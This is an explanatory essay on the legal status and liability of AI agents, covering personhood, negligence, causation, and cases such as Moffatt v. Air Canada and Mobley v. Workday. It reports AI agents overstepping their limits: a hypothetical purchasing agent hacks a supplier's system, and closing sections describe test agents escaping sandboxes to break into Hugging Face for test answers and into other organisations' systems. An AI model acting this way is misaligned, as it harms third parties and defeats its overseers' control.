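# AI Agents, Legal Rights and Legal Responsibility: How Unclear Status Can Become a Source of Power

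## What the law means by a person, a duty and liability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments, sending messages or changing code, with little human supervision. Businesses use agents to order goods, deal with suppliers and manage staff. In law, an AI agent is property. It cannot own what it buys, owe money for it or be sued. A human or a company has to hold the rights and duties that arise from what the agent does. Most of the debate over the legal status of AI is about which human or company that is, what happens when there is none, and whether an agent should ever hold rights or duties itself.

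An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, set up the shop as an experiment, using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lab's two founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna picked the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, and that in August it recommended its first dismissal, of a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna made the recommendation only after the lab told it to look up an attendance policy that it had written months earlier and then lost track of. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried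 it out.

Luna holds no rights and owes no duties here. The founders signed the lease, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs the workers. The lab therefore owes their wages, and a claim for wrongful dismissal would be against the lab. If Luna had dismissed the worker with no human review, there might have been more defendants. Diez notes in *From Hire to Fire* that both the business using an AI system and the vendor that designed it may then face liability.

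The answer is easy to find in San Francisco because the lab arranged matters that way in advance, but it would take more work elsewhere. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm where another Andon Labs agent, Mona, opened commercial accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers and ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A supplier with an unpaid invoice for gloves would have no claim against Mona. It would need to find a person, in the legal sense of the word, behind the order.

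### Natural and juristic persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Most legal systems distinguish these persons, also called subjects, from objects, which have no rights or duties. Cars and dogs are objects, even when they cause damage. Legal persons can be natural or juristic. Natural persons are human beings, while juristic persons, such as companies, universities and cities, exist in law because a statute or an act of registration created them. The idea of a juristic person goes back to the Roman *persona ficta*, which let a municipality or a religious body hold property and keep its obligations as its members changed.

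In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish juristic persons (they call them "fictional"), which the law creates, from natural persons, which it recognises. A legislature can therefore choose which rights a company has, and a court can dissolve the company or "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company and holding the people behind it liable. No court can dissolve a human being, and a state has very little room to withdraw a human being's basic rights. The phrase "giving rights to AI" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean creating a company-like entity connected with an AI system, for convenience and on terms that the legislature can revise. It can also mean acknowledging that the system already is the kind of being that has rights, whether or not that is convenient. Alexander and colleagues insist that the first is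 not a step towards the second.

Many lawyers describe legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can vary from one person to another. A company can own land, make contracts and sue, but it cannot marry or vote. A child can inherit a house years before being able to sell one. New Zealand gave legal standing to the Whanganui River in 2017, although strictly the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies the same idea to AI. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and some owed to it, and a legislature could assemble a different bundle for each type of system. An agent that nobody owns might need only the obligations that let a victim obtain compensation from it.

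Alexander and colleagues reject halfway statuses. They quote a New York judge who held in 2015, in a case about chimpanzees, that there is no "in-between" position of personhood. They also point to slavery, under which the law treated human beings as persons for some purposes and as objects for others, with incoherent and monstrous results. The two views are closer than they look, though, because Alexander and colleagues accept that a legislature may attach whatever rights and duties it likes to a juristic person. Their objection is strongest against giving a partial bundle of rights and duties to a being whose nature gives it a claim to full recognition. Partial bundles are ordinary for entities that exist only as legal devices, and every company has one.

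### One party's right is another's duty

A right in private law is always held against somebody. If a wholesaler has a right to $400 for bread, some identifiable party has a duty to pay it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out the standard account of this pairing in 1913, and the pairing has two consequences for AI agents.

If an agent cannot owe a duty, the other party has a matching right only if someone else owes that duty, which is the wholesaler's problem in Stockholm. A second consequence, which gets less attention, is that giving an entity rights places duties on other people, including some who never deal with it. If an AI agent could own a warehouse, everyone else would have a duty to keep out of it. If it could make contracts, its customers would have to perform theirs or answer to a court.

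### Fault, strict liability and liability for others

A party is liable when a court can order it to pay for harm or otherwise put things right. The usual ground is fault, meaning that the party intended the harm or failed to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable for failing to take reasonable care. Fault is a poor basis for liability when a machine does something that neither its maker nor its user foresaw, because a court then has to find some earlier human carelessness, such as inadequate testing or a badly chosen level of access.

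Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness or intent. If a microwave oven has a defect and burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer pays, however careful it was. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an essay from the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software and AI. The claimant still has to show a defect, so the rule does not cover an agent that works as designed and causes harm anyway.

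Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. A courier company, for example, pays when its driver negligently hits a pedestrian on the delivery round. Clifford Chance argues that the doctrine fails for AI agents. It makes the employer liable for a wrong that the employee committed, but an AI agent owes no duties, so it cannot breach one and commits no wrong for which someone else could be liable. Alexander and colleagues, however, list vicarious liability among the existing doctrines that may prove adaptable to AI, case by case. A legislature could also pass a statute that treats the agent's act as the act of its deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent to work. Without such a rule, a claimant has to rely on the deployer's own carelessness or on a defect in the product.

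The law of agency applies when one party, the agent, deals with outsiders on behalf of another, the principal. When a purchasing manager orders 500 chairs within her authority, the employer owes the price and she does not. Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), argues from British, Australian and American authorities that "AI agent" is a technological label and that no AI system is a legal agent, because it cannot give legal assent or take on a duty of loyalty. A human buyer who exceeds her authority can be personally liable to the supplier she misled. If Mona had exceeded its authority in ordering the gloves, however, the supplier could have claimed only against the business behind it, if at all.

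Unlike these doctrines, limited liability stops a claim from reaching other people. A company's owners normally do not owe its debts and lose only what they put into it. If an investor holds $10,000 of shares in a company that collapses owing $2 million, the investor loses the $10,000 and the creditors bear whatever the company cannot pay. Legislatures accept this because it lets people finance risky ventures without putting their homes at stake. Claudio Zucca, in work presented by Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of this kind, which gives the AI entity its own assets and caps what the people behind it can lose.

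### Four combinations of rights and duties

Rights and duties usually come together, but a legislature can grant or impose either alone. That gives an AI agent four possible positions.

| | No enforceable duties | Enforceable duties |
|---|---|---|
| **No rights** | Property: the position of every AI agent today | Legal actor: a proposed status with duties only |
| **Rights** | Rights without enforceable duties: others are bound to the entity, and nobody can hold it to its side | Full legal person: the position of an adult human being or a solvent company |

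The ship is the nearest old parallel to the legal actor. For centuries courts have heard claims against a vessel itself, seized it and sold it to pay the claimant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses the ship as its model for the ownerless agent. Alexander and colleagues instead interpret a suit against a ship, or against the 422 casks of wine that gave an 1828 American case its name, as only a way for a court to deal with the property of people who are absent or unknown. In their view, neither the ship nor the wine is responsible for anything. Under either interpretation, the court needs something valuable to seize, and a copy of a computer program, unlike a ship, may be worth nothing to a creditor.

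Rights without enforceable duties cause the most concern, but the combination is not always dangerous. A newborn baby can own a fortune and owes practically nothing. This causes little concern because a baby cannot do business, and the guardian who acts for it has duties of their own. The combination becomes a problem when the holder of the rights can trade, hire and litigate quickly.

Hardly anyone openly proposes this status. It would more likely arise in practice, when duties exist on paper but no claimant can enforce them. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could hold corporate rights while escaping accountability by cloning themselves. Zucca describes a version that doesn't require the software to act on its own initiative. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide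 one business among many small ones, each with very little money. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each entity then becomes ineffective, and the owner remains mostly protected from liability. Each entity would be a full legal person by statute, but a person it injured would collect almost nothing.

### Where the law stands

No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that the law treated AI systems as objects wherever it had addressed the matter, and they cite a 2024 Utah measure that expressly denies them personhood. Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025) found that the European Union, the United States and China are all reluctant to grant AI personhood and prefer to regulate the people and institutions that build and deploy it. European lawmakers once discussed "electronic personhood" for advanced robots but dropped the idea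 after heavy criticism.

Baeyaert also separates the question of whether an AI system is a person from the question of who pays for the harm it does, which people tend to merge in public debate. Strict and vicarious liability can make a human being or company pay while the machine remains an object. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) summarises work by Jason Allen and Florian Gamper that takes a similar position. They reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools", but hold that liability must in the end attach to natural or legal persons.

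This arrangement depends on being able to trace the act to somebody. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a classification by a team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which borrows from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person is accountable for them. New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a house dog, and the city answers for it. A system that helps an emergency room decide which patients to treat first is a dangerous dog, which calls for stricter rules but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and altered is more like a fox. A wolf is a dangerous system that no one controls or answers for, so the rule that the owner pays cannot apply to it. Scholars call harm without a responsible person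 a responsibility gap.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a technical scheme for binding agents to legal obligations that excludes ownerless agents. The scheme attaches every obligation to a legal person, does not register agents set up to act on their own behalf, and cuts off an agent that has become detached from its principal once its credentials expire. The paper leaves open whether the law should instead recognise such agents as persons, and on what conditions.

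### Power held by AI systems and power held by people behind them

Unclear legal status can give power either to the people behind an AI system or to the system itself, and in both cases an injured person may go unpaid. Suppose that an AI-run company injures someone and has no money. If a human owner set the company up, took out the profits and deliberately left it empty, the owner holds the power and uses the software and the company to avoid liability. Baeyaert warns that formal personhood for AI would make this easier, since developers and the companies controlling a system could shift blame onto it and would have less reason to test it well. If instead the software keeps the profits and controls how they are spent, and no human can replace it, the AI system holds the power, in the sense that it controls property and contracts that courts will protect.

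The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other. Making owners pay more than they invested would deter the first scheme, but in the second no owner has control, so there is no one to deter. Denying rights to AI systems would do little to stop an owner who hides behind an ordinary company with ordinary rights. Luna presents neither problem at present, because Andon Labs can cancel the debit card and is responsible for the shop. The two problems can also occur together. If an owner builds a company to operate without supervision in order to avoid liability, it may keep operating after the owner loses control of it.

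## How harm done by an AI agent can end with no one liable

An injured party can go uncompensated even when nobody has tried to avoid liability. Suppose a furniture maker with twelve employees does its purchasing through an AI agent that runs on a large AI company's model. The office manager asks the agent for oak boards by Friday at the lowest price it can find. The cheapest supplier shows none in stock. The agent exploits a weakness in the supplier's login page, gets into the inventory system and reassigns boards that other customers have reserved, corrupting the order records in the process. The warehouse cannot ship for a week, and the supplier loses $2 million in cancelled orders. Nobody told the agent to break in, and nobody at the furniture maker or the AI company knew about it until the supplier called.

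If the office manager had broken into the system herself, the supplier could have sued her. As things are, it has three possible defendants: the office manager as the user, the furniture maker as the deployer and the AI company as the developer. All of them may have a good defence. (The rules below are mostly American, though English law raises many of the same difficulties.)

### The user and the deployer

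The claim against the office manager is the weakest. To win in negligence, the supplier has to show that she owed it a duty of care and that her breach of that duty caused its loss. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that people have a general duty of care when they create a risk of physical harm, but no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss. A court might treat the corrupted records as damaged property, but most of the $2 million is lost sales. She also wasn't careless in asking a purchasing tool for cheap wood unless she had reason to expect trouble, such as an earlier break-in.

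Hacking statutes don't help much either. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission, but the office manager intended only to buy wood.

The furniture maker is a better target, because it chose the agent and decided what the agent could reach. Lawyers disagree about whether vicarious liability can extend to software. Herbosch, who generally thinks that existing law can cope with AI, considers vicarious liability misplaced here. Without it, the supplier would have to show that the furniture maker itself was careless, and Herbosch concedes that deployers have no overarching duty of care. A doctor who relies on an AI agent owes a duty to her patients, but a furniture maker may have no relationship with a company whose computers its agent happens to reach. If the two firms trade regularly,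 they may have a contract, but it may cap damages or exclude lost sales.

Suppose that the court does find a duty. It then has to decide how much supervision was reasonable. American courts have a formula for this from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the Learned Hand test. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

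B < P × L

Suppose it would cost the furniture maker $60,000 a year to have an employee approve everything the agent does outside the firm's own systems. If the chance of a $2 million break-in is 1% a year, the expected loss is $20,000, and the firm may reasonably skip the approvals. If the chance is 4%, the expected loss is $80,000, and skipping them is careless. The supplier has little hope of finding out which figure is right. The furniture maker probably doesn't know either, and the developer, which has the best data on how often the agent misbehaves, has reasons not to volunteer it. The supplier would do better to point to a cheap precaution, such as limiting the agent to ordinary order forms, if one was available and would have worked.

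### The developer

The supplier has no contract with the AI company, so the disclaimers in the AI company's terms of service do not bind it. But if those disclaimers stop the furniture maker from recovering its losses from the AI company, the supplier could win its claim against the furniture maker and still not be paid in full, because the furniture maker is a small firm that may not have $2 million.

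The supplier could also try a product liability claim, since Herbosch expects courts to classify AI agents as products. But American product liability does not cover purely economic loss, and the supplier would still have to prove a defect. To prove a design defect, it would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the agent was "not reasonably safe" without it. That takes expert witnesses and access to the developer's records. The developer can also point to its warnings as a defense, and Herbosch explains that these have to reach the people who use and oversee the product, not the person it injures. A notice telling business customers that the agent may take unexpected actions could therefore help the developer against a supplier who never saw it.

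Negligence claims face a different problem, which is proving causation. Even if the supplier proves that the AI company skimped on safety training, it must also prove that better training would have prevented this break-in, and even well-trained agents sometimes go wrong. Suppose agents of this kind break into somebody's system in 5 out of every 10,000 purchasing jobs, and proper training would have cut that to 3. Poor training then accounts for 2 of every 5 break-ins, so there is a 40% probability that it caused this one. Civil courts require causation to be more likely than not, so the supplier would recover nothing, and nor would any other victim who sued on the same evidence. If 100 victims had each lost $2 million, the AI company's carelessness would have caused about $80 million of harm, and the company would pay no damages.

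Some courts have dealt with this problem in medical cases. If a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's odds of recovery, the doctrine of "loss of chance" lets the patient claim compensation for the lost odds. On the figures above, a similar rule would give each victim $800,000. Herbosch wants courts to use such doctrines for AI, but he reports that they apply mainly to medical malpractice.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, pointed to another possible defence in 2025. As PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports, a defendant might argue that an output nobody predicted breaks the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm. The AI company might also blame the furniture maker for poor supervision, but Herbosch doubts this would work, because American law can hold a party liable for carelessness that made someone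 else's carelessness possible.

### Matthias's argument from control

Most of these obstacles concern particular rules or missing evidence. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the more radical claim that nobody could justly be held responsible for what some machines do, however good the evidence.

He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this premise well. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible again. For example, a homeowner who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if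 the candle explodes.

No manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. The error was also not an ordinary flaw, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, that software agents act out of their creators' sight, and that a human supervisor is often too slow or too expensive. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do. He also thought that society would not give them up, so it would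 have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

The purchasing agent fits the argument even if its model never changes after release, because the points about inspection, distance and supervision still apply. The argument is weaker as a claim about law, because Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the law often holds people liable for things they did not control. He concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point", although it is close to the central question in negligence law. A court would need to find only that releasing the agent with those safeguards was unreasonable given the risk, not that the AI company controlled the break-in. In another footnote Matthias dismisses statistics on elevator reliability as irrelevant to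 who is responsible, but the Learned Hand test for negligence depends largely on that kind of evidence.

### Laws that turn on intent

Some laws require more than unreasonable conduct for liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that criminal law, copyright and free speech law often make liability depend on what the person who caused the harm intended or knew. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so these laws may leave the use of AI immune. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. If a language model invents a criminal record for a senator, possibly no one knew about the claim. Copyright infringement does not require intent, but the highest statutory damages, up to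 $150,000 per work, apply only if the infringement was wilful.

The supplier's claim under the hacking statute has the same difficulty. The people involved did not intend to enter its system, and the supplier cannot sue the agent that entered it.

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would also hold the people who design and use the program to the objective standard of what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they themselves knew. Ayres and Balkin think these changes would do little harm. The law protects honest mistakes by human speakers because fear of liability might otherwise silence people with something worth saying, and a program has no such fear. But the company behind the program can fear liability, and may make the program say less. The proposal can meet this objection only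 if a standard of reasonable care leaves careful companies alone, which is plausible if courts can tell who was careful.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They draw on experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies. The law firm Jones Walker explains that developers, deployers or users could then be responsible for the conduct without the AI system becoming a legal person. This might help the supplier more than Ayres and Balkin's presumption, which helps only if a break-in was a foreseeable result of sending the agent to buy wood. But both are proposals, and for now a claim that requires intent would probably fail.

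### The case that ordinary law can cope

Herbosch blames much of the alarm on "technological exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so unusual that it needs new law. He argues that negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. Nobody has to foresee which cyclist a self-driving car will hit, or why its software will fail at that moment. Doctors cannot predict how each patient will respond to treatment, but courts still decide whether they took unreasonable risks, and courts can judge reliance on an unpredictable AI agent in the same way.

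This argument is convincing for cars and medical scans. For the purchasing agent, it depends on how broadly the court defines the category of harm. Bad orders are plainly foreseeable, but a furniture maker might never have thought of a break-in at another company. Herbosch bases his argument on "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks and so causes recognisable kinds of harm. He accepts that his conclusion might not hold for more autonomous systems. An agent that can write code, browse the web and operate other companies' software is not weak in this sense, even if its only job is to buy wood.

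But a model's generality also makes it harder for its developer to claim that a harm was a surprise. A company that has tested how well its model can hack will struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, and each publicised break-in by an agent makes the next one easier for deployers to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the exact way the harm came about was novel or obscure. Foreseeability will probably become less of an obstacle to liability over time.

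In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of legal experts, has come to a similar view. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded that established law, including contract, negligence and product liability, can largely deal with such harm without a special regime. But the taskforce also warned, according to the Law Gazette, that gaps may emerge in proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions. The taskforce's statement covers only non-deliberate harms, according to its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, so it is of limited help with laws that depend on intent.

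Herbosch's economic analysis favours strict liability for developers in most cases where the victim did not choose to use the AI system. He finds that current American law falls short of this, so his position does not imply that victims will receive compensation. He thinks courts could close some of the gap by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which brings strict liability. His dispute with writers like Matthias is about whether old legal principles can fix these shortcomings.

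### Which version of the gap survives

The Law Commission uses "liability gaps" for cases where "no natural or legal person is liable", according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). A victim can go uncompensated because no one was at fault, because no one can prove who was, or because the party at fault cannot pay.

Courts can judge both the choice to release the agent and the choice to use it, so Matthias's strong claim, that no one could be at fault, does not hold up as an account of the law. But if everyone took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway, the loss stays with the supplier. Alexander and colleagues observe that when harm by an object cannot be traced back to a person, the law treats the event as an "act of God". That is an odd way to treat a break-in that would have been a wrong, and probably a crime, if a human buyer had done it deliberately.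 Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, but under current law the furniture maker may have done so.

The problem of proof has the best support, because even those who think existing law can cope, including Herbosch and the UK taskforce, concede difficulties with causation. Defendants also hold much of the evidence. Herbosch suggests that firms without good records may find it hard to show they were careful, which would give them a reason to keep logs. But a log helps the supplier only if the supplier can get it, and that may first require finding out whose agent was involved. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that older nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and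 replaced under the law, whereas an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that role.

Inability to pay also remains a problem. A small firm may be unable to cover a $2 million judgment whether or not it uses AI. AI matters here mainly because it lets a firm with few assets do much more, and so cause much larger losses.

### How escaping costs becomes an advantage

In the earlier case where the chance of a break-in is 4% a year, the approvals cost $60,000 and would prevent up to $80,000 of expected harm to other companies, so a careful firm would pay for them. If the victims can never prove their claims, a firm that skips the approvals keeps the $60,000 and can undercut a competitor that pays for them. The competitor then has to accept lower profits or drop its own approvals. Developers face the same incentive with far larger sums at stake.

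Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, calls the general pattern organised irresponsibility. He argues that large finance and technology firms and governments make "more or less concerted efforts" to ensure that the benefits of AI are attributable to them and the harms are not. He calls the first stage "venture legalism", in which companies use the law, including its loopholes, to build risky technology quickly and make large returns. They can move across borders more easily than regulators can, and trade-secret law helps keep their systems out of public view. Veitch compares the likely result to the 2008 financial crisis, when the public paid for losses that relatively few people had caused.

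The paper gives little evidence of coordination, but the supplier's case suggests that not much is needed. Standard contract terms, an old rule about economic loss and the ordinary burden of proof are enough to leave the supplier uncompensated. Herbosch also gives a reason not to make developers pay for all the harm: full liability could discourage companies from building AI systems that benefit people who never pay for them, for example by reducing road accidents. But he proposes spreading the cost across society through insurance or subsidies, which would still compensate the victim.

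Veitch thinks this power belongs first to companies and later to AI itself. In the second stage, which he calls "algorithmic a-legality", autonomous systems act in ways the law cannot classify as legal or illegal, and no court can threaten or imprison them. His main example is AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money and computing resources.

The furniture maker's case fits only the first stage. The agent gained nothing from the break-in, and the firm can switch it off. Any savings from poor supervision go to the furniture maker, and any from poor training go to the AI company. Courts cannot punish software, but they can order the people who run it to pay or to stop, so Veitch concludes too quickly that law cannot control it. His argument is stronger where there are no such people, or where they can no longer shut the system down. An agent that held its own funds and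 paid for its own servers could keep whatever it gained by harming others, and each unpaid claim would leave it with more to spend.

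## What courts and companies did when AI agents caused harm

The furniture maker's case shows how a claim could fail. In Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* (2024), the business-law scholar Michael Duffy warned that real claims might fail for similar reasons, with companies using arguments about foreseeability and causation to escape both civil and criminal liability. A few courts have ruled on disputes that bear on this warning. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, much as the purchasing agent did.

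### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

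British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). It called the claim remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

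The airline may not have meant to claim that its chatbot was a person. Taken literally, its argument would also have excused it from mistakes by its human staff, which contradicts the basic rules of vicarious liability.

Moffatt won under ordinary negligence law. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect people to check one part of its website against another. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal awarded $812.02 in total.

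The Moffatt decision leaves harder cases open. It was easy to establish a duty of care to Moffatt, a customer who relied on what a business said, but the timber supplier was a stranger to the furniture maker's agent. The tribunal apparently heard no evidence about who had designed the chatbot, so it did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and a vendor. Its decisions also do not bind other courts.

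### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts that programs had made while no human was watching. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut off the exchange's feed of market prices. The exchange's system began closing out other customers' positions and bought Ether for them from B2C2's program at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set this price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

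Quoine argued that the trades were based on a mistake. A court can undo a contract if one party was fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other party knew. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority chose B2C2's programmer and asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known that anyone accepting the fallback price would do so by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who learned of such prices would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

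The majority's method works because B2C2's program was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's knowledge was a fair guide to what the program would do. The case did not decide how to treat less predictable software. If an agent built on a language model agreed to an absurd price, the people who trained the model would have had no view about that kind of trade, and the business using the agent might have known only that it had asked the agent to buy some Ether.

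American legislation also leaves this question largely to the courts. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that under a federal law from 2000, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The law does not specify when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of hiring software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected every time. Workday replied that it was not the employer and only supplied tools to employers.

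In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the central claims proceed. The anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and she held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. She relied on the allegation that the software took part in the decision instead of only applying criteria the employer had set. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

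The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, a company with money, not its software. The ruling helps with the responsibility gap by giving claimants a second defendant. But it depends on statutes that mention agents and prohibit some hiring practices because of their discriminatory effects, so Mobley does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. A supplier suing over a break-in has no such statute. Neither of Lin's rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

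### Companion chatbots and physical harm

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of the service's characters. The defendants argued that the character's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. They did not argue that the character was responsible for those words.

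In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

Many similar claims have followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege, under traditional product liability theories, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight more suits that state attorneys general announced against the company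 on one day in October.

These plaintiffs avoid some of the timber supplier's problems because they allege physical or psychological injury instead of lost sales, and they know whose chatbot it was. They still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and if a case settles, no court decides whether it did.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be closed to the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face's finding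 that the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were behind it. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. But in later litigation, California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the activity only when Hugging Face contacted the company, days after the attack. A court would need to resolve this discrepancy when deciding whether OpenAI had monitored its agents with reasonable care.

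A court would also want to know about an earlier warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team there noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The warning makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape, although foreseeing an escape is not quite the same as foreseeing an attack on another company.

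Intent is harder to establish. OpenAI published part of one agent's written reasoning about the attack, including the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human employee had written that, it would be strong evidence that they knew the attack was unauthorized. But existing hacking law requires a person or company to have had the necessary state of mind, and OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions.

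OpenAI acknowledged that its models had done it, called the incident a "warning shot" and tightened its test environments. In July it promised to help Hugging Face investigate and gave the company access to a programme for cyber defenders. It did not mention compensation. OpenAI's statement that customer data was unaffected refers to its own customers, so it does not contradict Hugging Face's finding about the five datasets.

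### Anthropic's cases and the British test

OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

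The instructions for these tests stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One continued even after concluding in its written reasoning that its target was real, while a newer model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

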